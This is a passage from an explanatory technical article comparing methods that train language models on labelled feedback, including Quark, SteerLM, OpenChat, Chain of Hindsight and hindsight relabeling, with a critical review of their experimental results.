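The ratings run from 1 to 5, and real Wikipedia text scored 4.07 overall. Unlikelihood training has an advantage here because it can penalise the token that starts a repetition. A reward token applies to the whole output, so the model has to learn which part was at fault. Combining the two methods produced a large gain, which shows that they complement each other.

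A text can be less repetitive and still be false or inconsistent. In the combined model's version of the officer's life, he dies in 1953 and marries in 1963, and the reward did not penalise this contradiction.

### What each part of Quark contributes

Lu and colleagues tested how each part of the method affected toxicity, using a separate set of prompts. The choice of token for sampling mattered most. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1, took the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, and averaged these scores over the prompts. The average was 0.194 when the model sampled new outputs with the top token, 0.286 when it used a random token, and 0.291 when the new samples came from the reference model.

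These results fit the theory of repeated rounds. If every sample comes from the reference model, the top token can only represent the best fifth of that model's outputs. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.183 when sampling from the reference model, compared with 0.035 when sampling with the top token. Sampling more often within the same 8,000 steps also lowered toxicity and made the outputs more varied.

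Similarly, using more groups lowered toxicity but moved the text further from the reference model and made it slightly less fluent. Toxicity fell because the top group contained a smaller and better share of the pool.

The KL penalty had a modest effect:

| Penalty | Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Estimated from the sampled tokens | 0.038 | 13.86 |
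| Exact, over the whole vocabulary | 0.035 | 12.72 |

Compared with no penalty, the exact penalty made the text somewhat more fluent but slightly more toxic, while the estimated penalty made it less fluent and more toxic. These differences were small. The text was fairly fluent even without a penalty, perhaps because the model was still imitating outputs from itself and the reference model. Training on the top group alone harmed fluency much more.

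### SteerLM and several scores at once

A single number can measure toxicity or repetition, but a chatbot's responses are harder to grade on one scale because a user may want jokes in one conversation and none in the next. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts several scores in the label and lets the user set each one.

They started with Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings for each response. They kept seven of the 13 rated attributes: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. They converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and trained a language model to predict them as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They then used this attribute predictor to rescore all the Open Assistant responses and to score 348,600 conversations from a dataset without such ratings. They rescored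 the human-rated responses because people misread instructions and differ in how strict they are, whereas a single predictor can apply a more consistent standard.

Next, Dong and colleagues used the ordinary loss to train the main model to write each response given its prompt and scores. In the landlord example, the deposit summary's label might include "quality:8,humor:0", and the rent summary's label might include "quality:2,humor:0". These scores are fixed grades, whereas Quark's tokens give an output's rank in a changing pool.

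The last step resembles one round of Quark. The model wrote new responses with the requested quality set to 9, and the attribute predictor scored them. Dong and colleagues then trained the model again on these responses, labeled with the predictor's scores, which could be lower than the requested ones.

At inference, the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model was given scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. GPT-4 graded its responses to 80 prompts, and its total score was 104.2 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's. However, GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM, by a margin that corresponds to winning 59 percent of comparisons. With so few prompts, the confidence intervals for the two models overlapped.

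Dong and colleagues then built up the method one step at a time:

| Training | Score as a share of ChatGPT 3.5's |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant without labels | 79.7% |
| With human ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| With fine-tuning on the 3,400 best-rated samples | 98.1% |
| With predicted scores as labels | 102.7% |
| With the additional datasets | 103.7% |
| With the model's own responses | 104.2% |

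Adding labels brought by far the largest gain, 16.5 points. But the baseline was trained on good and bad responses with nothing to tell them apart, so this gain doesn't show that labels work better than filtering. Guanaco 65B is a closer comparison because other researchers trained it only on the top-rated Open Assistant responses. It scored 102.4 percent, almost the same as SteerLM with Open Assistant data and predicted scores, though this comparison is also rough because the two used different base models.

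Users could control the attributes, but unevenly. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 raised the average toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104, with both values near the bottom of a scale that ends at 1. Humor changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke with humor set to 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any, but at 9 it told one. Also at 9, when asked for a good way to spend a day, it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" Dong and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request toxic text, and suggest restricting which attributes people can set.

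Scores for humor and creativity have little to do with whether a summary is right. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted more useful scores for *HelpSteer*, so they paid about 200 people to rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained Meta's open model Llama 2 70B with these five attributes and four from Open Assistant. They left out the last step of SteerLM because it had added little.

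The test was MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. SteerLM scored 7.54, PPO 7.21 and ordinary fine-tuning 6.29, although PPO used five times as much computing power. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, scored 6.98 at best. Much of SteerLM's lead came from the new ratings, which the other methods didn't use. With only the Open Assistant attributes in the label, SteerLM scored 6.9, slightly below DPO on the Open Assistant data.

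The experiment also showed why separate attributes can help. Removing correctness from the labels lowered the MT Bench score to 6.92 and made the model's writing more complex but less accurate. The verbosity setting controlled length well, raising the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but the complexity setting changed the reading level by little more than half a school grade.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM and got worse results than the original. The reimplementation moved far from the model it started from and had a very large perplexity, while a model that used labels in words stayed close. The reimplementation obtained its scores and responses differently from the original, which may have caused the problem.

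### Correcting mismatched outputs with SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM training teaches a model which responses went with which scores, but it doesn't check that the model's response to a requested label deserves that label. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *HelpSteer2* with SteerLM 2.0, which trains a model to approximate the distribution given by Bayes' rule, with the set of requested scores, a, as the label and an ordinary fine-tuned model as p₀. As before, q(a | x, y) is the chance that response y earns the label. The attribute predictor gives one number for each attribute, which the researchers converted into probabilities for the five possible grades using a Beta distribution centred on that number.

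They began with a trained SteerLM model, here called p₁, and had it write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They gave each response the weight

w = p₀(y | x) · q(a | x, y) / p₁(y | a, x)

and rescaled the ten weights to sum to one. A response gets a large weight if it probably deserves the requested scores, and a smaller one if p₁ already writes it too often. Training compares this target share with the share that the current model gives the response. If the target is higher, the response becomes more likely, and if it is lower, less likely.

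Suppose the model writes ten summaries of the landlord post after a request for full marks. At the start, the current model is the same as p₁, so each summary has a share of 0.1. If an accurate summary has a target share of 0.3, training pushes its probability up in proportion to the difference, 0.2. If a summary about a rent increase has a target share of 0.01, training pushes its probability down in proportion to 0.09. Ordinary feedback conditioning would train the model to write the bad summary after a low score, but would not directly train it to avoid that summary after a high score, because it would have no example of the two together.

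The researchers ran this procedure twice on Llama 3 70B and compared the result with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO. Both of these methods used the same attribute predictor to score responses, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in 2023. Most of the training data came from a much larger NVIDIA model. The researchers also trained two models on Open Assistant, where quality varies far more.

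| Training data and method | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly strong data, ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| Mostly strong data, SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| Mostly strong data, SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 0.591 |
| Mostly strong data, repeated DPO | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| Mostly strong data, PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
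| Open Assistant, ordinary fine-tuning | 6.75 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 0.514 |
| Open Assistant, SteerLM | 7.44 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 0.571 |

SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT Bench score, but it scored below ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, which also test chatbot responses, and on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. The MT Bench result deserves less weight because the researchers used that test to choose which saved version of each model to report.

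The two Open Assistant rows are better evidence for using labels. Labels improved every score and nearly doubled the one on Arena Hard when the training responses ranged from poor to excellent. When nearly all the responses were good, there was little difference in quality for the labels to mark.

These tests also only partly address the original complaint. The researchers trained SteerLM 2.0 on a single combination of requested scores, with full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and medium scores for complexity and verbosity. The results therefore show the quality of its responses at those settings, not whether it follows other settings more closely than SteerLM did.

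### OpenChat and the source as a label

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) avoided the cost of human ratings and attribute predictors by labeling each conversation according to the model that produced it. The training data was about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, roughly 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. The speakers' names served as the label, with "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant" in the GPT-4 conversations and "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant" in the others. After training, every prompt used the GPT-4 names.

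Labelling responses by the model that wrote them is crude, because a poor GPT-4 response gets a better label than an excellent GPT-3.5 response. Still, when GPT-4 graded 128 conversations from each model, the GPT-4 conversations scored higher overall.

The researchers also multiplied the loss on GPT-3.5 conversations by 0.1. They derived such weights from a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. But every response with the same label has the same reward, so this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A perfectly trained model would therefore produce the same responses after the GPT-4 label regardless of the weights. In a real model, the weights can still matter because both labels share parameters and there are over ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations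 as GPT-4 conversations.

The experiments on Llama 2 13B separate the two effects. The figures are average win rates against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks:

| Training on all the conversations | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3% |
| Labels only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither | 52.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. A model trained on the GPT-4 conversations alone averaged 64.5 percent, so the weaker GPT-3.5 conversations seem to have helped once the model could tell the two groups apart. Prompting the trained model with the GPT-3.5 label made its responses considerably worse, which confirms that it had learned to use the label. Removing some of the GPT-4 conversations also hurt performance more than removing the same proportion of GPT-3.5 ones, even though the GPT-4 group was much smaller.

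### Use in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence that leading models still use reward tokens or attribute scores as labels, but developers disclose few details of their training, so some may use them privately. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's documentation for its fine-tuning toolkit still included a SteerLM tutorial. Attribute scores can also be used as rewards instead of labels, as in *HelpSteer2*, which combined the predicted scores into a single reward for PPO and DPO. The paper also used SteerLM to help build its dataset, giving it random scores so that it would write responses in varied styles.

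Researchers were still studying the idea in November 2026. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) list instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and DPO as the typical ways to align a model after pretraining. Their method begins during pretraining and builds on the good and bad labels of Korbak and colleagues. The new labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Castillo, Liu and colleagues condensed these features into 844 labels and marked some as present or absent in each short stretch of text.

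Quark and SteerLM put the label in the same input stream as the prompt, while Castillo and colleagues feed it through a separate encoder, whose output the main model can use but the text cannot change. Their 3-billion-parameter model followed the requested features more strongly than comparable open models steered by prompting or by changes to their internal activity. It also held up against adversarial prompts that worked against those methods. But like CTRL's codes, these labels describe what a text contains, and most don't grade it.

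## How does Chain of Hindsight use comparisons between outputs?

Chain of Hindsight takes two outputs that people have compared and joins them in one training text, whereas Quark, SteerLM and OpenChat label each output separately. Liu and colleagues expected this to teach the model what separates a good answer from a bad one. In their tests, people preferred the resulting answers to those of models trained with PPO or with a single label per output. In normal use, though, the model has no bad answer to compare with the one it is writing, and the experiments leave some doubt about how much the pairs contribute.

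### From a comparison to a training text

The training program picks a sentence template at random and fills it with the two outputs. The paper lists 24 templates. Some suit any task, such as "bad: … better: …", while others are only for summaries or only for dialogue, such as "you are an unhelpful assistant: … you are a helpful assistant: …". Half the templates put the preferred output first and half put it last. One template, as printed, labels the preferred output "bad" and the rejected one "good", presumably by mistake. The raters only chose between outputs, so the templates can include which output they preferred but not why.

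The label tokens carry no loss. If y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one, and both count towards the loss, a text with the rejected output first has the loss

−log p(y⁻ | x, "Bad") − log p(y⁺ | x, "Bad", y⁻, "Good")

and a text with the preferred output first has the loss

−log p(y⁺ | x, "Good") − log p(y⁻ | x, "Good", y⁺, "Bad")

A user's prompt ends with "Good" or a similar label and contains no earlier answer. Only the term −log p(y⁺ | x, "Good") trains the model for exactly this case, but the paper's two descriptions of the loss differ on whether they include it. If the loss counts only the last output in each pair, the pairs would only train the model to write an answer after reading another one.

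The standard command in the instructions that Liu and colleagues published with their code makes this less of a problem. It produces four kinds of text from the comparisons: the preferred answer alone with its label, the rejected answer alone with its label, and the pair in each order. Whichever account is right, the model is therefore sometimes trained to write a good answer without another answer before it. The instructions also describe a variant that uses only single answers as "not predicting sequence of outputs". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the main version predicts both outputs in a pair.

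The extra texts increase the compute needed for training. The four texts from one comparison contain six answers in total, whereas filtered training would use one. Liu and colleagues list sequence length as a limitation, especially when a sequence holds many outputs.

### What the second answer can add

The three summaries of the landlord post illustrate what an ideal model would learn from pairs. The reference model again writes the rent summary 50 percent of the time, the vague one 30 percent and the deposit one 20 percent. A single rater now compares two samples and always prefers the deposit summary to the vague one and the vague one to the rent one.

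Out of 100 random pairs, 38 contain the same summary twice, and the rater skips them. Another 30 pair the rent summary with the vague one, 20 pair rent with deposit, and 12 pair vague with deposit. The vague summary wins 30 comparisons and the deposit summary wins 32. A perfectly trained model would then write the following:

| Prompt after the post | Rent | Vague | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0% | 48% | 52% |
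| "Bad", the rent summary, "Good" | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| "Bad", the vague summary, "Good" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In a pair, "Good" means "better than the other one". If the earlier answer is terrible, even a mediocre one counts as "Good", so the model writes the deposit summary less often than it would after "Good" alone. If the earlier answer is mediocre, only the best summary counts as "Good".

With "Good" alone, the model gives the deposit summary a probability of 52 percent, the same as it would learn from a single label on each output, or from the 62 winning summaries with no labels at all. So in the ideal case, the pairs don't improve the answers users get from the usual prompt. With limited data they might still help, because the model can infer the topic, length and much of the wording of the second answer from the first, so the difference in quality is a larger part of what it still has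 to predict.

### Two safeguards

The preferred and rejected answers are often nearly alike, especially in dialogue data, which makes copying easy. If two 100-token answers share their first 90 tokens, a model can predict most of the second by repeating the first. This teaches it little about the task, because it will have no earlier answer to copy when it is used.

To discourage the model from copying earlier text, the training program hides a random 0 to 5 percent of the earlier tokens. Unlike loss masking, this removes the tokens from the model's input, so the model has to fill the gaps using the prompt and the language patterns it has learned. However, at least 95 percent of the earlier text usually remains available for copying. Liu and colleagues don't report an experiment without hiding tokens, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

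The other safeguard protects the model's general abilities by also training it on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, with the usual next-token loss. Each step used 512 feedback examples and 2,048 examples of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues applied both safeguards to the competing methods too, so neither explains why Chain of Hindsight did better.

Liu and colleagues tested general ability on 22 standard language tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average score was 40.60 before fine-tuning and 40.95 after Chain of Hindsight. With one example, it rose from 42.53 to 43.14. They took this as a sign that their method is less prone to the "alignment tax", a loss of general ability that can follow training on human preferences. The evidence for that is thin, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by only 0.06 points with no examples and not at all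 with one. Most of Chain of Hindsight's gain with no examples also came from a single task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

### What the raters preferred

The main experiments fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from 2021, and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The training data combined three public sets of human comparisons:

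- 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions, from OpenAI's WebGPT project
- Anthropic's comparisons of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness
- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts

Other models generated the outputs in these datasets, so GPT-J learned from their successes and failures rather than its own. Training was entirely offline, and Liu and colleagues left repeated rounds of training on new samples to future work.

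For the evaluation they hired 75 English-speaking raters, who saw two outputs at a time and could declare a tie. The raters judged summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each side won, with ties making up the rest:

| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
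|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Unlikelihood training | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| A single label per output | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60 percent of its comparisons with both PPO and training on single labels. The lead over single labels matters more for judging the paired format, since both methods use labels and learn from good and bad outputs. However, under the published code's default settings, each answer appears in three training texts, while it would appear in only one if the code used only single labelled answers. The paper doesn't state how long each model trained, so some of the advantage could come from more training on the same answers.

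Unlikelihood training had worked well against repeated tokens in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it did badly in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues concluded that penalising rejected answers, which consist mostly of ordinary English, damaged the model's ability to write.

On summaries, the lead over PPO was smallest for accuracy, at 38.7 to 31.8 percent, and largest for coverage, at 49.2 to 28.9 percent. Length might explain part of this pattern, because a longer summary can cover more of a post. The paper doesn't report average lengths, but it prints four examples, and in three of them the summary from Chain of Hindsight is longer than the one from the original GPT-J. For a post about dating again after a long relationship, GPT-J wrote 16 words:

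> Someone is struggling after coming out of a long-term relationship …

Chain of Hindsight's 52-word summary also mentioned that the person wanted tips on flirting and didn't want to be completely alone. The longer summary is more useful here, but the raters' preference doesn't show whether they would still choose Chain of Hindsight at equal length.

The dialogues were partly artificial. Having people chat with every model would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues took recorded conversations and replaced each of the assistant's turns with the tested model's output. They kept the human turns, which had been written in reply to the original assistant's messages. If the tested model asked a useful question, for example, the next human turn would not answer it. The paper gives the number of raters but not the number of comparisons, and it reports no confidence intervals for the win rates.

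### How strong was the PPO baseline?

A win over PPO means little if the PPO model was poor. Liu and colleagues tuned PPO and the reward model to get the best results they could, but they don't report the reward model's accuracy or the strength of the KL penalty, so readers can't easily compare their PPO baseline with others.

In human ratings of summaries, Chain of Hindsight led fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone by 15.8 percentage points and PPO by 14.5. These leads should have differed more if PPO had improved much on this fine-tuning. On dialogue, the leads were 20.3 and 13.5 points, so PPO seems to have helped more there. This evidence is rough and indirect because raters compared each method with Chain of Hindsight and never compared the two directly.

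Later results with other labels were also less one-sided. In *HelpSteer2*, SteerLM 2.0 and PPO used the same attribute predictor, and each did better on some tests. Liu and colleagues' figures are good evidence that Chain of Hindsight beat their own PPO model, but weak evidence that it beats PPO in general.

### Automatic tests

Liu and colleagues also scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, in this case the Reddit poster. Chain of Hindsight scored highest, PPO came second, and single labels scored slightly lower than PPO.

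The automatic test for dialogue measured how often a model could tell which of two recorded conversations people had preferred, without having to write anything itself. Chain of Hindsight did best again, but recognising a good answer is a different skill from producing one. The test also puts PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO leaves ranking to a separate reward model. The human ratings are better evidence on dialogue, even though the conversations were artificial.

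Another experiment did give the model its earlier answers. The user asked for a summary, then for "a good and accurate summary", and then for a better and more accurate one. The Chain of Hindsight model's ROUGE scores rose at the second and third requests, while the PPO model didn't improve. This fits the example of the three summaries, where a mediocre earlier answer led the ideal model to write a better one. It's also expected from the training data, because the Chain of Hindsight model had trained on texts with two summaries of the same post, and PPO doesn't use such texts. The method may therefore suit revision better than first attempts, but ROUGE can't show whether the later summaries were more accurate, as the user had asked.

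### Wording and model size

To test whether varying the wording of the labels helped, Liu and colleagues trained another model with plain good and bad labels. Raters comparing the two models' summaries preferred those from the model with varied labels 15.1 percent of the time and those from the model with plain labels 10.6 percent of the time, with ties in the other 74.3 percent. The text of the paper gives 14.1 and 11.6 percent instead, an even smaller difference. The model with plain labels also beat PPO, by 42.4 to 32.1 percent.

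A small effect makes sense, because "a better summary is" conveys almost the same information as "good". In March 2023, Liu and colleagues simplified the templates in their code and reported similar performance. Neither result shows whether more informative feedback, such as a critique identifying the error in a particular summary, would help.

Model size seemed to matter more. On the summary benchmark, the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning, while larger ones did better with it than with any of the alternatives. This is likely in part because conditioning can require extra capacity, which small networks lack. Larger models are also better at using earlier text in their input, which the pair format relies on. The trend suggests that the method might work even better on today's much larger models, but these experiments can't establish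 that, and the alternatives have also improved.

### Koala and later work

The comparison with Koala tested whether Chain of Hindsight could make up for weaker data. A group including Liu and Abbeel made Koala, a chatbot, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. Liu and colleagues used several methods to fine-tune LLaMA on the public comparison datasets, which contain answers from models weaker than ChatGPT, and asked raters to compare the results with Koala.

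The model trained with Chain of Hindsight performed about as well as Koala, even though the test questions came from the same source as Koala's training data. The models trained with single labels or by ordinary fine-tuning did much worse. This supports the claim that pairs add something beyond single labels, though the doubt about unequal amounts of training applies here too. When Liu and colleagues combined the two datasets, using the ChatGPT conversations only as positive examples, the resulting model was slightly better than Koala. ChatGPT's answers were still a valuable source of good examples, and adding the comparisons helped only a little.

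*Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (Liu and Abbeel, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. A Decision Transformer trains on each recorded attempt separately, so it can't directly combine information from several imperfect attempts. Liu and Abbeel put several attempts in one sequence, ordered from lowest total reward to highest, and gave every attempt the highest total in the sequence as its target return. The early attempts therefore serve as examples of falling short of the target. Attempts always appear in this order, whereas half of the language templates put the better answer first.

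Chain of Hindsight trains the model to write both outputs in a pair and relies on the labels to distinguish them. Direct preference optimization, now a standard method, can use the same data, but it gives both outputs the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model.

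## How can a failed output be given an instruction that it fulfils?

A developer can change the instruction to match what the failed attempt achieved, then train on that attempt. For example, if an agent sent to fetch a red ball brings back a blue one, the new instruction can be to fetch a blue ball. The idea comes from robotics, where a goal is often just a position and is easy to change. With language, a person or a program has to write the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to language models, but they used only two instructions, which mark an answer as right or wrong. Later researchers working on agents rewrite the goal itself, which is a different method with different results.

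### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

In hindsight experience replay, the agent receives a goal as well as the current state. Each step is stored in a memory called a replay buffer, which records the state, action, reward, next state and goal. The method then stores the same step again with a different goal and a reward recalculated for that goal. In the simplest version, the new goal is the state in which the attempt ended. The new record is still accurate because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not what that action does.

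A toy problem shows why this helps. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one bit per step and has to reach a random target pattern. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the agent will almost never reach the target by chance, and failed attempts all get the same reward. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm solved it for 50. Hindsight replay treats the pattern the agent reached as the target, so every attempt supplies a success. The network can then generalise to targets it has never reached.

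Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, rewarding it only for success. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay and none without it. Replay worked best with four or eight new goals for each step, chosen from states that the arm reached later in the same attempt. Random states from all of training worked worst. Using more than eight new goals hurt performance because too few of the records then had the original goal.

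The method assumes that a program can determine which goal a given state satisfies. For the robot, the program only has to read the position of the box.

### Writing the new instruction in words

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to goals stated in language. Its agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects and was given instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball." When the agent picked up the wrong object, the method needed a sentence describing that object.

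The researchers trained a second network to write these instructions. Each time the agent succeeded, its final state and instruction formed a correct pair, and the network learned from these pairs to predict the instruction from the state. When the agent failed, the network wrote an instruction for the final state, and the researchers added the attempt to the replay buffer with that instruction and a positive reward.

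This works because learning to describe an outcome is easier than learning to produce it. Relabeling began after 1,000 successes, when the second network got only about 20 percent of instructions right, and its accuracy later rose to 78 percent. An agent without relabeling succeeded only about 10 percent of the time after five million steps. An agent with a perfect relabeling program soon reached 40 percent, and HIGhER nearly matched it.

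Errors in the new instructions did surprisingly little harm. In a separate test, each of the four attributes in an instruction had a 50 percent chance of being replaced with a wrong one, so only about one instruction in 16 was entirely correct. The agent still performed 80 percent as well as it did with perfect relabeling. In this environment, a wrong instruction usually contains some correct words, and the agent can learn what they mean from many examples.

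Unlike the original method, HIGhER needs some successes before it can start. It also can't write instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball", because it describes only what the agent did.

### Hindsight instruction relabeling step by step

Zhang and colleagues treat the instruction as the goal and the language model as the agent. Their method, hindsight instruction relabeling, repeats three steps:

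1. The model receives questions from a training set with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples its outputs at a fairly high temperature, a setting that controls how random they are, so that they vary.
2. A script compares each final answer with the known one. If the answer is right, the instruction stays. If it's wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
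3. The model trains on the resulting pairs, and then the cycle starts again.

The training program also cuts outputs at random points, moves the tokens before the cut into the input, and trains the model to write the rest under an instruction that the rest fulfils. This would allow separate feedback on each sentence or paragraph. In the experiments, however, the script checked only the final answer, so the rest normally got the same verdict as the whole output. The main effect was probably to give more weight to the later tokens, which include the answer.

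The full loss is

L = L_supervised + α · L_contrastive + β · L_entropy

with α = 1 and β = 0.001. The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. For the second, let pᵢₖ be the probability that the model gives to output i after the question and instruction of example k. For n examples trained together,

L_contrastive = −Σᵢ log [ pᵢᵢ / (pᵢ₁ + pᵢ₂ + … + pᵢₙ) ]

Suppose there are two examples, and the model gives the first output a probability of 0.6 with its own question and instruction and 0.2 with the other example's. This output contributes −log(0.6/(0.6 + 0.2)), or 0.29, to the term. If the 0.2 falls to 0.05, the contribution drops to 0.08. The term is meant to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. But another example usually has a different question, and perhaps a different instruction too, so the term may mainly teach the model to tell questions apart. Zhang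 and colleagues don't test the method without the term.

The entropy term is a sum of p log p, which is lowest when the model spreads its probability widely. This encourages the model to keep trying new answers. Label smoothing has a similar effect. It gives 80 percent of the target probability to the actual next token and spreads the other 20 percent over the vocabulary.

### Results on reasoning tasks

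The main experiments used FLAN-T5-large, a Google model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 12 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Ten tasks were multiple choice, and the other two were counting objects and sorting words. Zhang and colleagues trained a model for each task on 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the other 20 percent.

Relabeling raised the average score from 26.8 percent before training to 67.7 percent. PPO reached only 34.7 percent, and filtered training scored a little over 11 points below relabeling. The comparison with PPO doesn't support much of a conclusion. PPO did no better than the untrained model on five of the 12 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues chose its settings by trying 16 combinations on a single task. Those settings let PPO change only two layers of the network.

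Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers averaged 64.1 percent, less than relabeling. This is surprising, since a correct answer contains more information than a verdict on a wrong one. Relabeling's lead comes from two tasks in which people swap objects and the model has to track who holds what. With five objects, fine-tuning scored 17.0 percent and relabeling 61.2 percent. With seven, fine-tuning scored 13.4 percent and relabeling 42.6 percent. Fine-tuning did no better than guessing on either task, so it may have needed different settings. On the other ten tasks, fine-tuning averaged 73.9 percent and relabeling 70.8 percent.

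Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method on three tasks:

| Version | Geometric Shapes | Tracking, three objects | Logical Deduction, three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.3% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Without partial outputs | 86.1% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2% | 100.0% | 48.3% |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7% | 100.0% | 23.3% |

Performance fell most when either of the two parts that keep the model from becoming too certain was removed, and neither part involves hindsight. Without label smoothing, the model scored below random guessing among three options on Logical Deduction. This suggests that the method is fragile when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples.

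The results for a smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, support the same conclusion. It beat the larger model at tracking seven objects, by 68.3 to 42.6 percent, but lost at tracking five, by 36.8 to 61.2. The smaller model did almost twice as well on the harder version as on the easier one. Random variation between training runs is a likely explanation, but the paper gives only one figure for each task and no measure of spread.

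### A quality label or a new goal

The instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" labels the output's quality, just as "Bad" does. For finer feedback, Zhang and colleagues suggest instructions such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data", which would also be quality labels.

Hindsight experience replay, by contrast, uses a new goal that somebody might want. For the failed summary of the landlord post, "A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent", a matching instruction would be "Write a sentence about a tenant whose rent has gone up". The sentence correctly demonstrates this other task, so it's a good example instead of one to discard or label "Bad".

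This kind of relabeling requires an output from which the goal it reached can be identified. If a model answers (B) when the correct option is (A), it is hard to tell which question (B) would answer. Some arithmetic problems are more suitable. In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a program replaces the target in the prompt with the result that the model's steps produced. For example, if the target is 24 and the steps make 22, the new target is 22.

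*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) compared the two approaches on agents that use websites. Suppose an agent checks seven suppliers and finds that the best one is just above the user's price limit. It has failed the task but made a complete and correct comparison. In Ding's method, one language model lists what the attempt achieved and writes a natural request that it fulfils. A second model from another developer then checks whether the request matches the attempt.

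Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo at tasks from WebArena, a set of web tasks, and used them to train other models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 tasks that were not used to collect data:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Failures after "the following attempt failed" | 14.5% |
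| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random goals | 20.4% |
| Relabeling with matching goals, without DPO | 24.0% |
| Relabeling with matching goals, with DPO | 26.5% |

Training on failures labeled as failures scored only 0.6 points higher than training on unlabeled ones, while pairing failures with goals that matched them did far better than either. But the comparison may understate the benefit of labels. Ding describes the labeled set as equal in size to the set of failures, so it may not have included the 500 successes. Without them, the model would have had no examples of good work to contrast with the bad.

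Training with random goals beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, even though the goals didn't match the attempts. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than accurate goals, such as extra practice in operating websites.

### Hindsight Supervised Learning

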